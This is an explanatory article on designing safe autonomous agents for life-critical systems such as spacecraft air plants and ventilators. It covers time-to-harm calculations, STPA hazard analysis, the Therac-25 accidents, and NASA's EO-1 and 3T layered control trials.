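# Safe agent design for life support and other high-consequence autonomous systems

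## What makes a system life-critical, and what a safe agent is

A life-critical system is one whose wrong action or loss of function can kill people. One example is the air plant of a crewed spacecraft, which removes the carbon dioxide the crew breathes out, replaces the oxygen they use, and keeps pressure, temperature and humidity in a range people can live in. It is part of a larger environmental control and life support system. *The Impacts of Cabin Atmosphere Quality Standards and Control Loads* lists water recovery, waste management and emergency response among that system's functions. Intensive-care ventilators, which push gas into the lungs of patients who cannot breathe well enough alone, are also life-critical, as are aircraft flight controls and automatic insulin pumps.

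Life-critical equipment has long been controlled automatically. Here, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. A valve that opens when a reading gets too high barely meets this definition. Software that decides when to regenerate a filter bed, which fans to run when power is short and whether to wake the crew meets it fully. So does software that adjusts a ventilator breath by breath, which doctors have already tried on patients.

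### Why switching off is not enough

Many dangerous machines can be made safe by stopping them, for example by halting a train or cutting the power to a factory robot. A safe state is a condition that a system can stay in without causing harm. A fail-safe design enters a safe state when something breaks. Railway air brakes are the textbook example. Air pressure keeps them released, so a burst pipe stops the train.

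A sealed cabin with its air system off has no safe state, because the people inside keep breathing. NASA's technical brief *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* describes a near-fatal example, Soyuz 23, which landed on a freezing lake in a blizzard in October 1976. The two cosmonauts kept the capsule's systems off to save power and took in air through a valve above the waterline. Then a waterlogged parachute dragged the capsule under, and the ventilation had to be closed to keep water out. By the time a helicopter had hauled the capsule to shore, both men were alive but incapacitated by carbon dioxide. Each shutdown made sense at the time, but together they cut off the crew's air supply.

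Cabins and ventilators therefore need a fail-operational design, one that keeps delivering its essential function after a fault, because stopping would itself cause harm. A damaged air plant may waste water, run noisily and let the temperature drift, as long as it keeps removing carbon dioxide. Huttenbach and Oram (1990), in *Life Support*, included a shut-down hierarchy among the safety systems they sketched for a crewed space habitat. A hierarchy is useful because it allows some equipment to shut down while the rest keeps running.

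An airliner cannot stop at altitude, but its automation can if a pilot takes over. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* that aviation's present safety arguments rely on this transfer of authority to a human, and that the arguments weaken as crews shrink. Some safe states are safe only for a limited time. Suspending an insulin pump, for example, is the right response when a patient's blood glucose is falling, but leaving it off for many hours makes a person with type 1 diabetes dangerously ill.

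### Hazard, risk and reliability

Harm means injury or death. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to harm when combined with unfavourable surrounding conditions. For example, stopped carbon dioxide removal is a hazard because it can make a crew member lose consciousness, which is a harm. The definition includes surrounding conditions because the same stoppage in an empty cabin would hurt nobody.

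Alves and colleagues describe risk roughly as the expected harm from hazardous outcomes, calculated by multiplying each outcome's severity by its probability and adding the results. They also consider epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that more evidence could in principle remove, though doing so may be impractical. Engineers can estimate the risk from records for a pump that has run for decades, but with a new agent this ignorance may be the bigger part of the problem.

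Safety differs from reliability, which is the probability that a system performs its specified function for a stated time. An air plant can be reliable but unsafe if its agent reads only one carbon dioxide sensor, mounted beside the clean-air outlet. The plant could run for years without a breakdown and hold that reading steady while the gas collects around a crew member asleep in a badly ventilated corner. According to NASA's brief, local build-ups that fixed sensors miss may explain some of what looks like heightened sensitivity to carbon dioxide in space. By contrast, a railway signal that turns red at every flicker of its power supply is unreliable but safe, because it delays trains without causing collisions.

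The signal can be unreliable and still be safe because red is a safe state. When a system has no safe state, every loss of its essential function puts people in danger, so it must be reliable to be safe. But a reliable system can still be unsafe, as with the badly placed sensor.

### Time to harm

The danger of an interruption depends on the time to harm, which is the interval between loss of the function and injury. Detecting the fault, deciding what to do and restoring the function all have to happen within that interval.

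NASA already writes some requirements in this form. Its Spaceflight Human-System Standard, in the revision approved in July (NASA, 2026), sets a seven-minute limit on how long a crew can be left hanging in their harnesses after their capsule lands upside down in water. A medical review behind the rule concluded that a crew weakened by spaceflight must be upright by then to avoid falling blood pressure and loss of consciousness. It also found that their thinking could suffer after three and a half minutes. The crew may therefore lose the ability to rescue themselves in half the time it takes for them to come to harm, so any plan that relies on them as the backup has to use the shorter limit.

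For a ventilated patient who makes no breathing effort, the interval is similarly short and depends mostly on the oxygen already in the lungs. A sleeping adult uses 0.36 grams of oxygen a minute, or about a quarter of a litre, according to NASA. The lungs hold about 2.5 litres of gas after a quiet breath out. If the patient has been breathing ordinary air, about 14 per cent of that gas is oxygen, roughly a third of a litre, which lasts little more than a minute. If the patient has been breathing pure oxygen, the lungs hold more than two litres of it, enough for about eight minutes. These figures are for healthy lungs, and intensive-care patients generally have less in reserve. In any life-support system, a reserve of what people need, or room to hold what poisons them, gives more time before a failure causes harm.

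### The cabin example

A spacecraft cabin has a much larger store, and the time it buys is easy to calculate. The quantity to follow is the partial pressure of carbon dioxide, the share of the total air pressure that this one gas contributes. Space agencies usually give it in millimetres of mercury (mmHg); ordinary air at sea level has a total pressure of 760. If the air is well mixed and nothing leaks, the pressure changes according to

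dp/dt = k(G − u)

where p is the partial pressure of carbon dioxide, G is the rate at which the crew produces the gas and u is the rate at which the plant removes it. The agent controls u. The constant k converts kilograms of gas into pressure, and it follows from the ideal gas law: k = RT/(MV), with R the gas constant, T the absolute temperature, M the mass of a mole of carbon dioxide and V the cabin volume. For 100 cubic metres at 295 kelvin (about 22 °C), k is about 4.2 mmHg per kilogram.

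NASA's brief gives a crew member's carbon dioxide output as 1.04 kg a day with a session of exercise and 0.91 kg without. A 1996 chapter from the National Academies reports a similar output of 469 to 500 litres a day per person, or 0.84 to 0.99 kg, depending on the temperature assumed for the volume. Four people at 1.04 kg a day produce about 0.173 kg an hour. If removal stops, u is zero and the gas's partial pressure rises by about 0.73 mmHg an hour.

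Whether that is fast depends on the limit. NASA's *6.0 Natural and Induced Environments* (2025) limits the one-hour average pressure to 3 mmHg. This limit appears to be current, because the change log of the July 2026 revision records no material change to it since 2022. If the cabin is at 2 mmHg when the plant fails, the pressure passes 3 mmHg after a little over 80 minutes. The one-hour average lags by half an hour, so it exceeds the limit just under two hours after the failure.

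Nobody is in danger of dying at that point, because 3 mmHg is a cautious limit with a wide margin above it. NASA's earlier requirements accepted levels between 3.8 and 7.5 mmHg, and the agency lowered the limit because of flight experience and research, much of it on headaches. Among 49 astronauts on the International Space Station, 19 reported headaches, and NASA chose 3 mmHg to keep their incidence below 1.4 per cent. Several studies on the ground found no loss of mental performance at the concentrations that spacecraft and submarines maintain. The station itself often exceeds 3 mmHg. *Carbon dioxide as a multisystem threat in long duration spaceflight* (Evans, 2025) gives its typical range as 2.3 to 5.3 mmHg. In the example cabin, the pressure would reach 4.5 mmHg, beyond which crews have reported fatigue and nausea, after about three and a half hours. It would take nearly 18 hours to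 reach 14.9 mmHg, the level that the crew of Apollo 13 survived.

G varies a good deal around its average, though. With all four people asleep, the climb slows to about 0.46 mmHg an hour. One person exercising hard gives off 0.30 kg an hour, more than the whole crew produces on average, and with the other three at ordinary work the pressure would rise at 1.8 mmHg an hour during the exercise. Volume matters just as much, since halving the cabin's volume doubles k. In a sealed space of one cubic metre, which is still much larger than a spacesuit, one person awake and at rest would add about 18 mmHg an hour.

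Oxygen runs down far more slowly than carbon dioxide builds up. The same four people use about 3.3 kg of oxygen a day, and the cabin air holds nearly 28 kg. They would take about 30 hours to lower the oxygen pressure they inhale from its normal 149 mmHg to 127 mmHg, a level at which NASA sees no sign of harm to people living on Earth. Carbon dioxide reaches its limit much sooner, so it is the natural example to follow.

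A backup absorbent lengthens the time further. The space station keeps canisters of lithium hydroxide, which binds carbon dioxide chemically. NASA rates lithium hydroxide as simple and highly reliable, but each canister works only once. Based on the chemical equation, absorbing 1 kg of carbon dioxide takes about 1.1 kg of lithium hydroxide, so the example crew would need at least 4.5 kg a day.

Real removal equipment does not deliver whatever u the agent requests, either. A newer amine scrubber that NASA has tried on the station removes 3.7 kg of CO2 a day at 2 mmHg, which is adequate for three people but marginal for the example crew of four, who produce 4.16 kg. At that fixed rate, the CO2 pressure would rise by about 1.9 mmHg a day even if the machine worked perfectly, though in practice a sorbent bed tends to take up more gas as the pressure rises, which slows the increase.

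That is a question of operating envelope, the conditions for which engineers designed and assessed a system. Apollo 13's lunar module left its envelope abruptly when an oxygen tank exploded in the service module. It carried supplies for two people for two days but now had to support three people for four days, three times as many person-days. Its carbon dioxide equipment still worked but was going to run out of absorbent. The command module's spare canisters were the wrong shape, so the crew adapted them with plastic bags, duct tape and a suit hose. The partial pressure of carbon dioxide fell from 14.9 to 1 mmHg. Systems can also leave their envelopes during routine operations. *Overview of Carbon Dioxide Control Issues* covers the periods when a Space Shuttle was docked to the station and both crews shared an atmosphere. An agent tuned only to the station crew would have faced a value of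 G for which it had not been tuned.

### What counts as a safe agent

Engineers mean different things by a safe agent. Tran, Chien and colleagues, in *Safe Agents in Space*, define agent safety as ensuring "the health and continued operation of the spacecraft". This definition suits their uncrewed satellite, which can respond to trouble by shutting down its instruments, turning to collect sunlight and waiting for instructions. But it doesn't cover human safety. On a crewed vehicle short of power, the most convenient load to shed might be the cabin fans, which the crew need. Similarly, a ventilator fault can harm the patient without damaging the machine.

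A second approach defines safety as staying within stated limits, such as 3 mmHg of carbon dioxide. This is practical because a controller can check a limit every second, but safety then depends on how good the limits are. A crew at 5 mmHg was within NASA's old range and would be outside the current one, though nothing about the crew has changed. Averaging can also hide peaks. According to the National Academies chapter, the cabin on one seven-day Shuttle mission averaged about 2 mmHg but spent five hours at a peak of 9. A limit also gives no guidance once the agent can no longer stay within it. NASA deliberately leaves carbon dioxide values for abnormal situations out of its standard and has each programme set its own. After a failure, an agent with only the 3 mmHg rule would have no reason to prefer 4 mmHg to 9.

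The broadest definition of safety is about risk to people. Alves and colleagues report a version from the machine-learning literature, in which safety means reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of unintended hazardous outcomes. NASA sets some of its requirements in terms of risk. It accepts decompression sickness in up to 15 per cent of exposures, with 95 per cent statistical confidence, but requires programmes to prevent the severe form. For life-threatening injury from the forces of launch, abort and landing, it accepts a risk below 0.1 per cent in most cases and below 0.7 per cent in the rarest. NASA also removed carbon dioxide from its table of maximum allowable concentrations because it now manages the gas by the expected loss of health and performance.

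This definition gets the purpose right, but it is the hardest to use. Someone has to decide what is acceptable and for whom. A new agent has no record from which to estimate the probabilities, and a controller cannot use a figure like 0.1 per cent to decide what to do with a valve in the next ten seconds.

The goal of a life-critical agent must therefore be to keep risk to people acceptably low, and limits express that goal in a form a controller can act on. The vehicle or device matters to the extent that people depend on it. A safe cabin agent keeps the crew's risk acceptably low across its whole operating envelope, including the hours after the main air plant has failed, when the agent may be unable to meet the 3 mmHg limit but still has to choose what to do.

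## Turning hazards into limits the agent must keep

A carbon dioxide limit, such as 3 mmHg, covers only one of the ways an agent could hurt a crew. It might also vent cabin air to space or switch off a fan beside a sleeping crew member. Engineers use hazard analysis to look for such possibilities, ideally before the system is built, and then write limits that rule them out.

### Starting from failures

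Failure modes and effects analysis works upward from the parts. The analyst lists every component of the air plant and each way it can fail, then traces each failure's effects through the surrounding equipment to the crew. For example, a valve can stick open, stick closed or leak. If the valve between the cabin and a filter bed sticks closed, air stops reaching the bed and carbon dioxide builds up in the cabin.

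Fault tree analysis starts with an accident and works down through its possible causes, which the analyst joins with AND and OR gates. For example, a crew is overcome by carbon dioxide without warning only if carbon dioxide removal stops AND the alarm stays silent. Removal stops if the fan fails OR a valve sticks OR the power fails. If removal has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping during a mission, and the alarm has a one-in-a-hundred chance of staying silent when needed, the probability of the accident is one in 100,000.

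Multiplying like this is valid only if the two failures are independent. If one power supply feeds both the plant and the alarm, losing it disables both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or mistake disables several supposedly independent parts. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe one in the *STPA Handbook*, on an aircraft whose ventilation system was meant to keep smoke from a faulty battery out of the passenger cabin. The battery fault also shut down the unit that powered the ventilation system, so the ventilation valves could not move. The battery's manufacturer had expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

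A careful analyst can include a shared power supply in a fault tree, but accidents in which nothing fails are harder to foresee. The Mars Polar Lander slowed its descent with engines that its software had to shut off at touchdown. Sensors on the legs were meant to detect touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. The software's requirements didn't mention these signals, so the software treated them as a touchdown and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev aircraft landed so softly in a crosswind that switches in its landing gear did not register its weight. A safeguard against using the thrust reversers in flight therefore stopped them from deploying. The pilots expected the reversers to work and applied high engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment.

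Leveson and Thomas conclude that methods based on breaking a system into parts cannot identify such causes. That seems too strong, since an analyst who thought of a false touchdown signal could add it to a fault tree. But neither method gives the analyst much reason to think of it, because the analyst is mainly looking for things that break.

### STPA for the cabin agent

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. The analyst looks for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, whether or not anything has broken.

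The analysis begins with losses, meaning outcomes that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the cabin, the main one is the death or injury of a crew member. The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to it, assuming the worst surrounding conditions. Two are enough for this example:

- H1: a crew member breathes air containing too much carbon dioxide.
- H2: the cabin pressure falls too low for the crew.

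Leveson and Thomas advise listing at most about seven to ten hazards and not naming components in them. "Scrubber failure" would be a poor entry because it is a cause of H1, and an analyst who started from it could easily overlook H1's other causes.

Each hazard can be restated as a constraint. H1 becomes "no crew member may breathe air with carbon dioxide above the limit". The analyst can also write constraints that apply after a hazard has occurred. For example, if carbon dioxide exceeds the limit, the agent must reduce the crew's exposure as far as the remaining equipment allows. This gives the agent a reason to prefer 4 mmHg of carbon dioxide to 9 mmHg after a failure.

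The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what and what feedback they receive. The crew and mission control are at the top. They set the agent's targets and can override it. The agent commands the valves and fans, and receives readings of carbon dioxide, temperature and fan speed. It also keeps a process model, a stored estimate of conditions such as how full a filter bed is. Drawing the diagram can immediately expose a flaw, such as the agent controlling a fan in the sleeping quarters without receiving any readings from there.

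Suppose the plant has two filter beds that take turns. One absorbs carbon dioxide from the cabin air while the other is open to space, where the vacuum draws the gas out. For each command, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not switch to the fresh bed when the bed in use is full | H1 |
| Wrongly given | The agent turns off the sleeping-quarters fan to save power while someone is asleep there | H1 |
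| Wrong time or order | The agent opens a bed's vent to space before closing its valve to the cabin | H2 |
| Wrong duration | The agent stops clearing a bed too soon, then puts it back into service when it is needed | H1 |

The context matters in every row, because turning off the fan is harmless when the sleeping quarters are empty. The context must describe the true state of the cabin, which may differ from the agent's estimate. Existing safeguards don't justify removing a row, because STPA is a worst-case method. Spare lithium hydroxide canisters might protect the crew after a missed bed change, but the crew might already have used them.

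Finally, the analyst works out causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. The agent might miss a bed change because a sensor has drifted, or because it estimates how full the bed is from a timer set for four people while visitors are aboard. Harm can also follow a correct command. If a valve sticks when the agent orders the change, and the agent has no valve-position sensor, it may carry on as though the change had happened. Leveson and Thomas describe assuming that an earlier command took effect as a common flaw. Each scenario suggests a further requirement, such as a second sensor, a count of the people aboard or a position switch on the valve.

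### From a constraint to a testable limit

The constraint in the first row of the table, "the agent must switch to the fresh bed when the bed in use is full", has no deadline, so nobody can test it properly. Leveson and Thomas leave the number of seconds "TBD" (to be determined) in their example of an aircraft's automatic brakes. For the cabin, the deadline comes from the time-to-harm calculation.

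Once the bed is full, removal stops. With one person exercising hard and three at ordinary work, the partial pressure then rises by about 1.8 mmHg an hour. Let p be the pressure reading when the bed fills, e the most by which the sensor could read low, and d the time in hours that the valves need to move. To keep the true pressure below 3 mmHg, the agent must give the command within

t = (3 − p − e)/1.8 − d

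hours. With a reading of 2 mmHg, a possible error of 0.3 mmHg and three minutes for the valves, t is about 20 minutes. At a reading of 2.5 mmHg, it is less than four minutes. An agent that normally keeps the cabin air cleaner therefore has more time to deal with a full bed.

The constraint can now require the agent to command the change within 20 minutes of the bed filling, when the reading starts at 2 mmHg or less. To test this, engineers can feed carbon dioxide into a sealed chamber at the exercise rate, let a bed fill and time how long the agent takes to command the change. The 20 minutes start when the bed is actually full, so they include any delay in detecting this. A real bed fills gradually, so the engineers must also define "full", perhaps as the point where the bed removes less carbon dioxide than the crew produce. The 20-minute limit is cautious, because NASA's 3 mmHg limit applies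 to a one-hour average.

### The Have Leash analysis

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) applied STPA to a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network trained by trial and error in simulation would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The network's commands would pass through runtime assurance, software that monitors a running controller and intervenes before it breaks a safety limit. This software would keep the wingman clear of the lead aircraft and inside the permitted airspace. A separate monitor would hand control to a safety pilot aboard the wingman if the aircraft exceeded other limits, such as the limit on its angle to the airflow. The pilot could also take over at any time.

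The team listed five losses and six hazards, each with a matching constraint. They took one hazard, an overly aggressive manoeuvre, from a rule for an existing collision-avoidance system that an automatic recovery must not itself harm the pilot or aircraft. The team then drew 17 signals within the wingman and looked for ways individual signals could be unsafe.

Many of the resulting requirements concern the connections between components. The network, the runtime assurance and the airframe must share a clock, because late commands could make the flight unstable. If the network sends nothing, the runtime assurance should use the last command it received. If it has never received one, it must act as if told to maintain the current manoeuvre. The switch between computer and pilot should default to the pilot when it has a fault. Before anyone turns the runtime assurance back on in flight, the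 crew's interface must check whether the aircraft is already too close to the lead or outside its airspace, because there may be no safe command left to send. The analysis also led the team to add six signals to the design, including status reports from the network to the crew.

Hobbs and colleagues describe the requirements as early-stage research, and many are still too vague to test. Several call for a "reasonableness" check or an unspecified contingency plan. The team also did not specify how often the runtime assurance is allowed to miss a dangerous command or correct a safe one. Many of the protections depend on the safety pilot, who must, for example, watch for the lead aircraft's jet wash because the runtime assurance does not monitor it. An operational unmanned aircraft would have no safety pilot aboard, and a cabin agent may have to act while the whole crew is asleep. The flight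 test was hypothetical, so the analysis does not show whether the requirements would prevent accidents.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, shows what can happen when engineers leave software out of a hazard analysis and then rely on that software for safety. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, causing deaths and serious injuries. Nancy Leveson, who later co-wrote the STPA handbook, and Clark Turner describe their investigation in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

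The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment, because the filter that evened out the X-rays absorbed much of the beam. If the machine fired at that current without the filter in place, the patient received a huge dose.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which physically prevented dangerous combinations of settings. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, replaced many of these with software checks. The company's March 1983 safety analysis was a fault tree that explicitly excluded remaining software errors. It did assign the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, but the company did not justify the figure.

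In June 1985, a woman in Marietta, Georgia, felt intense heat during treatment. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with a typical dose of around 200. The following month, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed a key to proceed, as was standard practice, and tried four more times with the same result. Operators had grown used to the machine's frequent stops, and one at another hospital said her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible. A company technician later estimated that the Hamilton patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

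The company suspected a faulty switch on the turntable but could not reproduce the fault. It improved the switch system and claimed the new design was at least 100,000 times safer. A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to verify the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator also asked for one. The company did not install it at the time, and four more overdoses followed. Leveson and Turner report that the modifications the company announced in 1987 included a hardware circuit that would shut off the beam after a single pulse at a dangerous level.

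The Therac-20 provides the best evidence that the interlocks mattered. Investigators found related faults in its software, but those faults had injured nobody because the hardware interlocks were still there. An STPA constraint could also have protected patients before anyone found the programming error. The rule "The beam must not fire at X-ray current unless the filter is in place" applies whatever causes the wrong command, although such a rule is easy to write in hindsight. An equivalent interlock for the cabin is a mechanical link that stops a filter bed's vent from opening while its cabin valve is open.

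Leveson and Turner note, however, that most computer-related accidents have come from errors in the requirements, such as not specifying how to handle certain conditions, rather than from programming errors of this sort. The Mars Polar Lander later failed because of a requirements error.

### Incomplete lists and comparisons of methods

No analyst can show that a hazard list is complete. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete, but their claim covers only the ways a given command can be unsafe. It does not guarantee that the analyst has thought of every situation or put every command in the diagram. An analyst who forgets that visitors may board the spacecraft could consider all four types for the bed change and still miss the badly set timer.

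The results also depend on who does the analysis. Hobbs and colleagues drew three of their six hazards from earlier studies of crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together. Interviewees raised problems, such as the loss of GPS, that the team found hard to classify as hazards or causes. The team put 14 of these on a separate list by checking whether each could cause a hazard already identified. Another team might have sorted them differently. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, says that engineers need practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. He also presents a newer way of building scenarios, after eight years of testing.

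STPA's defenders can reply that its structure makes gaps easier to find. Analysts must link every unsafe action to a hazard and every hazard to a loss, so outsiders can check the reasoning. If an unsafe action matches no hazard, that suggests a hazard is missing. Later steps can also catch earlier mistakes. For example, an analyst who mislabels a command as feedback will still consider what happens if it is late or absent. Older methods also rely on judgement, as the Therac-25 fault tree shows.

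Leveson and Thomas report that in every evaluation, STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, at much lower cost. In some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found the cause. These cases are a good test because the analysts could not rely on hindsight. But Leveson and Thomas advocate the method, and their handbook gives no counts of the hazards or scenarios that each method found. Counts alone would not show whether STPA finds more, because one analyst may write five entries for what another writes as one.

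Engineers can limit the damage from gaps in the list by adding protections that respond to the hazard itself. The Therac-25's shutdown circuit, for example, reacted to a dangerous pulse whatever had caused it. In the cabin, a carbon dioxide alarm with its own sensor and battery would sound whether the cause was a full bed, a stuck valve or something nobody had listed. Such a device must be truly independent of the agent, which is not guaranteed. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, written 30 years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that are still in use.

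## Layered agents that check each other's commands

A hazard analysis produces rules, such as never opening a filter bed's vent to space while its cabin valve is open. One way to enforce them is to build the agent in layers that work at different speeds, with each layer checking the commands it receives before acting on them. NASA has flown such an agent on a satellite and run others on life-support equipment on the ground, and the engineers involved published candid accounts of what went wrong.

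### One command, three layers

The usual design has a planner at the top, an executive in the middle and real-time control at the bottom. The planner works over minutes to hours. Given a goal, such as keeping carbon dioxide below 3 mmHg on a day when the crew will exercise, it searches for a schedule that the available power and equipment can support. The executive works over seconds, turning each item on the schedule into a series of commands and trying a different series if the first one fails. Real-time control drives the valves and fans and reads the sensors continuously. Planning is kept separate from real-time control because searching for a schedule takes too long to be part of a loop that must respond fast enough to operate a valve.

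Suppose the crew of the example cabin will exercise at 15:00. The planner schedules a bed change for 14:30, so that a fresh bed is in use by then, and checks that nothing else needs the same power. At 14:30 the executive turns "change beds" into four commands: close the fresh bed's vent, open its cabin valve, close the full bed's cabin valve, and open the full bed's vent. It checks each command's conditions before sending it. For example, it holds back the last command until a position switch shows that the full bed's cabin valve has closed. Real-time control then applies the same rule to every vent command, whatever its source. A wrongly ordered sequence could let out the cabin's air only if it got past both checks and any mechanical link.

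Each layer reports its failures to the layer above. If the cabin valve sticks, real-time control reports that it has not moved, and the executive tries again or uses another method. If nothing works, the planner draws up a new schedule, perhaps with the exercise postponed. Engineers call this principle cognizant failure, meaning that each layer can detect when it has not achieved its task. It guards against the flaw that Leveson and Thomas describe, in which a controller assumes that an earlier command took effect.

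### The agent aboard EO-1

The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, a software agent, began running in 2003 on Earth Observing One (EO-1), a NASA satellite that photographed the Earth. The agent looked for events such as eruptions, floods and breaking ice in the satellite's images and scheduled more images of them. A satellite in low orbit typically has eight chances a day to communicate with the ground, so the agent had to work for long periods without supervision. The safeguards that Tran and colleagues built into the agent protected only the spacecraft, since nobody was aboard.

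The planner, CASPER, worked on a scale of tens of minutes. It compared its plan with a model of the satellite, picked out a conflict, changed the plan to remove it, and repeated this until no conflicts remained. The executive, SCL, worked on a scale of several seconds. It checked the satellite's state before sending each command, confirmed that the command had arrived, and checked again when the effect was due.

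The executive's commands passed through a software bridge to the flight software that operated the satellite. Operators could use the bridge to block the agent's commands or shut down part or all of the agent. The flight software's fault protection rejected dangerous commands from any source, including the ground, and put the satellite into a safe state if it was already in danger. The team knew fault protection was not foolproof, so they designed the agent to avoid needing it.

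Specialists in each part of the satellite studied the commands the agent could issue and listed the ways those commands might damage the spacecraft. For each hazard, the team considered safeguards at four levels and built every one it could with reasonable effort. Two of the hazards show how the levels overlapped.

| Level | Hazard: an instrument left on too long overheats | Hazard: instruments are exposed to the Sun |
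|---|---|---|
| Operations procedures | Check that an "off" command follows each "on" command within the time limit | Check which way the satellite points whenever the instrument covers are open |
| Planner | Schedule "on" and "off" together, within the time limit | Schedule turns only for times when the covers are closed |
| Executive | Time the instrument and switch it off if it has been on too long | Block turns while the covers are open |
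| Flight software | Shut the instrument down | Put the satellite into a safe state if the covers are open and it points near the Sun |

The time limits came from the satellite's operations documents, which allowed one instrument 19 minutes and another 60. To test their models, the team had the planner recreate past observations and compared its commands with those operators had sent. If two commands were in a different order, the team might have overlooked a constraint.

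The agent gained autonomy in phases so that the team could measure its performance and build confidence. Freed, Bonasso and colleagues report in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* that NASA allowed it aboard only after EO-1 had completed its main mission. They also suggest that managers could extend an agent's freedom gradually, letting it first adjust the timing of a fixed sequence of commands, then change their order, then choose between methods of reaching a goal, and later choose which goals to pursue. A cabin agent might begin by moving a bed change by a few minutes, and only much later decide which fans to turn off when power is short.

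### Four anomalies in orbit

On 1 April 2004, the agent photographed Prudhoe Bay in Alaska. It was due to prepare the image for analysis and then run two programs on it, one to identify snow, water, ice and land, and another an hour later to detect cloud. The preparation succeeded, but a bug in the flight software's timing code caused the executive to treat it as a failure. The planner had already committed to the first program and could not withdraw it, but the executive blocked it because the image did not appear ready. The planner had time to remove the second program from its schedule.

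On 15 July 2004, the satellite failed to start a scheduled transmission of its stored images. A rule in the executive's model allowed the transceiver to be switched on only if its voltage and current readings were correct, but those readings are valid only once it is on. Because the transmission had not taken place, the executive also blocked the next command, which would have erased the images. Operators started the transmission manually and recovered the data.

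The anomaly of 31 January 2005 began when operators switched on the transceiver for an unscheduled contact. The planner's model allowed the transceiver to change only from off to on or from on to off. Since it was already on, the "switch on" command in the next planned contact created a conflict, which the planner resolved by deleting the contact. The operators later switched the transceiver off, but the planner did not restore the contact because its start time was too close.

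On 26 February 2005, after the satellite had photographed part of Peru, a surge in processor load kept the executive from processing an update that an instrument cover had closed. The executive resent the command to close it, which did no harm.

The executive's checks were useful, particularly in July 2004, when they stopped the agent from erasing images it had not sent. But the satellite was healthy throughout, and none of the four anomalies began with a command that endangered it. The anomalies therefore provide little evidence of how well the layers would stop a dangerous command.

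They do show that a check can block something the system needs. EO-1 could tolerate a missed contact, but the July error would be serious in a cabin. If a rule prevented the air plant from starting until its airflow reading was normal, and the reading was normal only when the plant's fan was running, the plant would never start. Blocking a doubtful command is safe only if the system can do without the action for a while.

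Tran and colleagues report that incorrect models of the satellite were the most common cause of anomalies, although they give no counts. They had no realistic test rig, so they relied on simulators built on several wrong assumptions about the satellite. For example, the rig had no transceiver, and the simulation kept the voltage and current at their "on" values, so the faulty July rule caused no problems in testing.

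### Life-support trials with 3T

NASA's Johnson Space Center has tried layered control on life-support equipment, using an architecture called 3T after its three tiers. *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions* (Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, 2002) describes a 1997 test in which four people lived in a closed chamber for 91 days. Wheat in a separate chamber produced enough oxygen for one of them, and conventional equipment supplied the other three. From 6 October to 19 December, a 3T agent moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between the crew's chamber, the wheat chamber, an airlock and several tanks. It planned these transfers around harvests and the burning of solid waste every four days.

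In earlier tests, engineers staffed the control console for two eight-hour shifts a day, or 112 hours a week. With 3T they needed six to eight hours a week, plus six hours for each waste burn and three for each planting or harvest. People still had to calibrate sensors, tune the control strategies and start the incinerator's software. They also suspended some of the agent's control when the agent could endanger someone, for example by injecting carbon dioxide into the wheat chamber while people were inside.

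A later test used 3T to control equipment that turned urine and washing water into drinking-quality water. The equipment's four linked units had more than 200 sensors and actuators, and the agent ran them for 16 months, until April 2002. *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery, 2003) describes its failures in detail. No crew depended on the water, but the first unit contained bacteria that could go only five or six hours without a flow of waste water.

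The bacteria first died during preparations in 2000. A failing power supply reset the control computers, which set the pump speeds to zero. The reset came after the last human check at about 11 pm, and staff found the colonies dead in the morning. Growing new ones took two weeks. When the resets became more frequent, the team disconnected the agent from two units and ran them manually, because they considered a catastrophic control failure much more likely than a hardware failure. After replacing the power supply, they waited two weeks before reconnecting the agent, and they kept staff on duty around the clock until the agent detected a failed pump.

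Every six weeks or so, a faulty network packet stopped the executive, which 3T's designers call the sequencer. Its unread messages built up until, after about an hour, the communications server crashed, which stopped real-time control. The pumps and valves stayed at their last settings. Once, a pump emptied a tank and pushed air into the filters that cleaned the water last. Another time, a high-pressure unit drew air into its membranes and ruined them.

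The team fixed this with watchdog timers, which act when an expected signal doesn't arrive. If real-time control received nothing from the executive for five minutes, it put each unit into a protected state. The timers protected the equipment from network failures for the rest of the test. A cabin agent would need something similar, but its protected state would have to keep removing carbon dioxide, perhaps by switching between beds on a fixed timetable.

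Bonasso and colleagues report that the system ran unattended for 6,684 of the 6,768 hours in the test period, or 98.75 per cent. The test period was 282 days, well short of the full 16 months. An engineer still checked the system remotely every six hours. Hardware failures stopped it about 25 times, and the building lost power five or six times. Bonasso and colleagues say the water team allowed fully autonomous operation after the first month, but Freed and colleagues say it was after three months.

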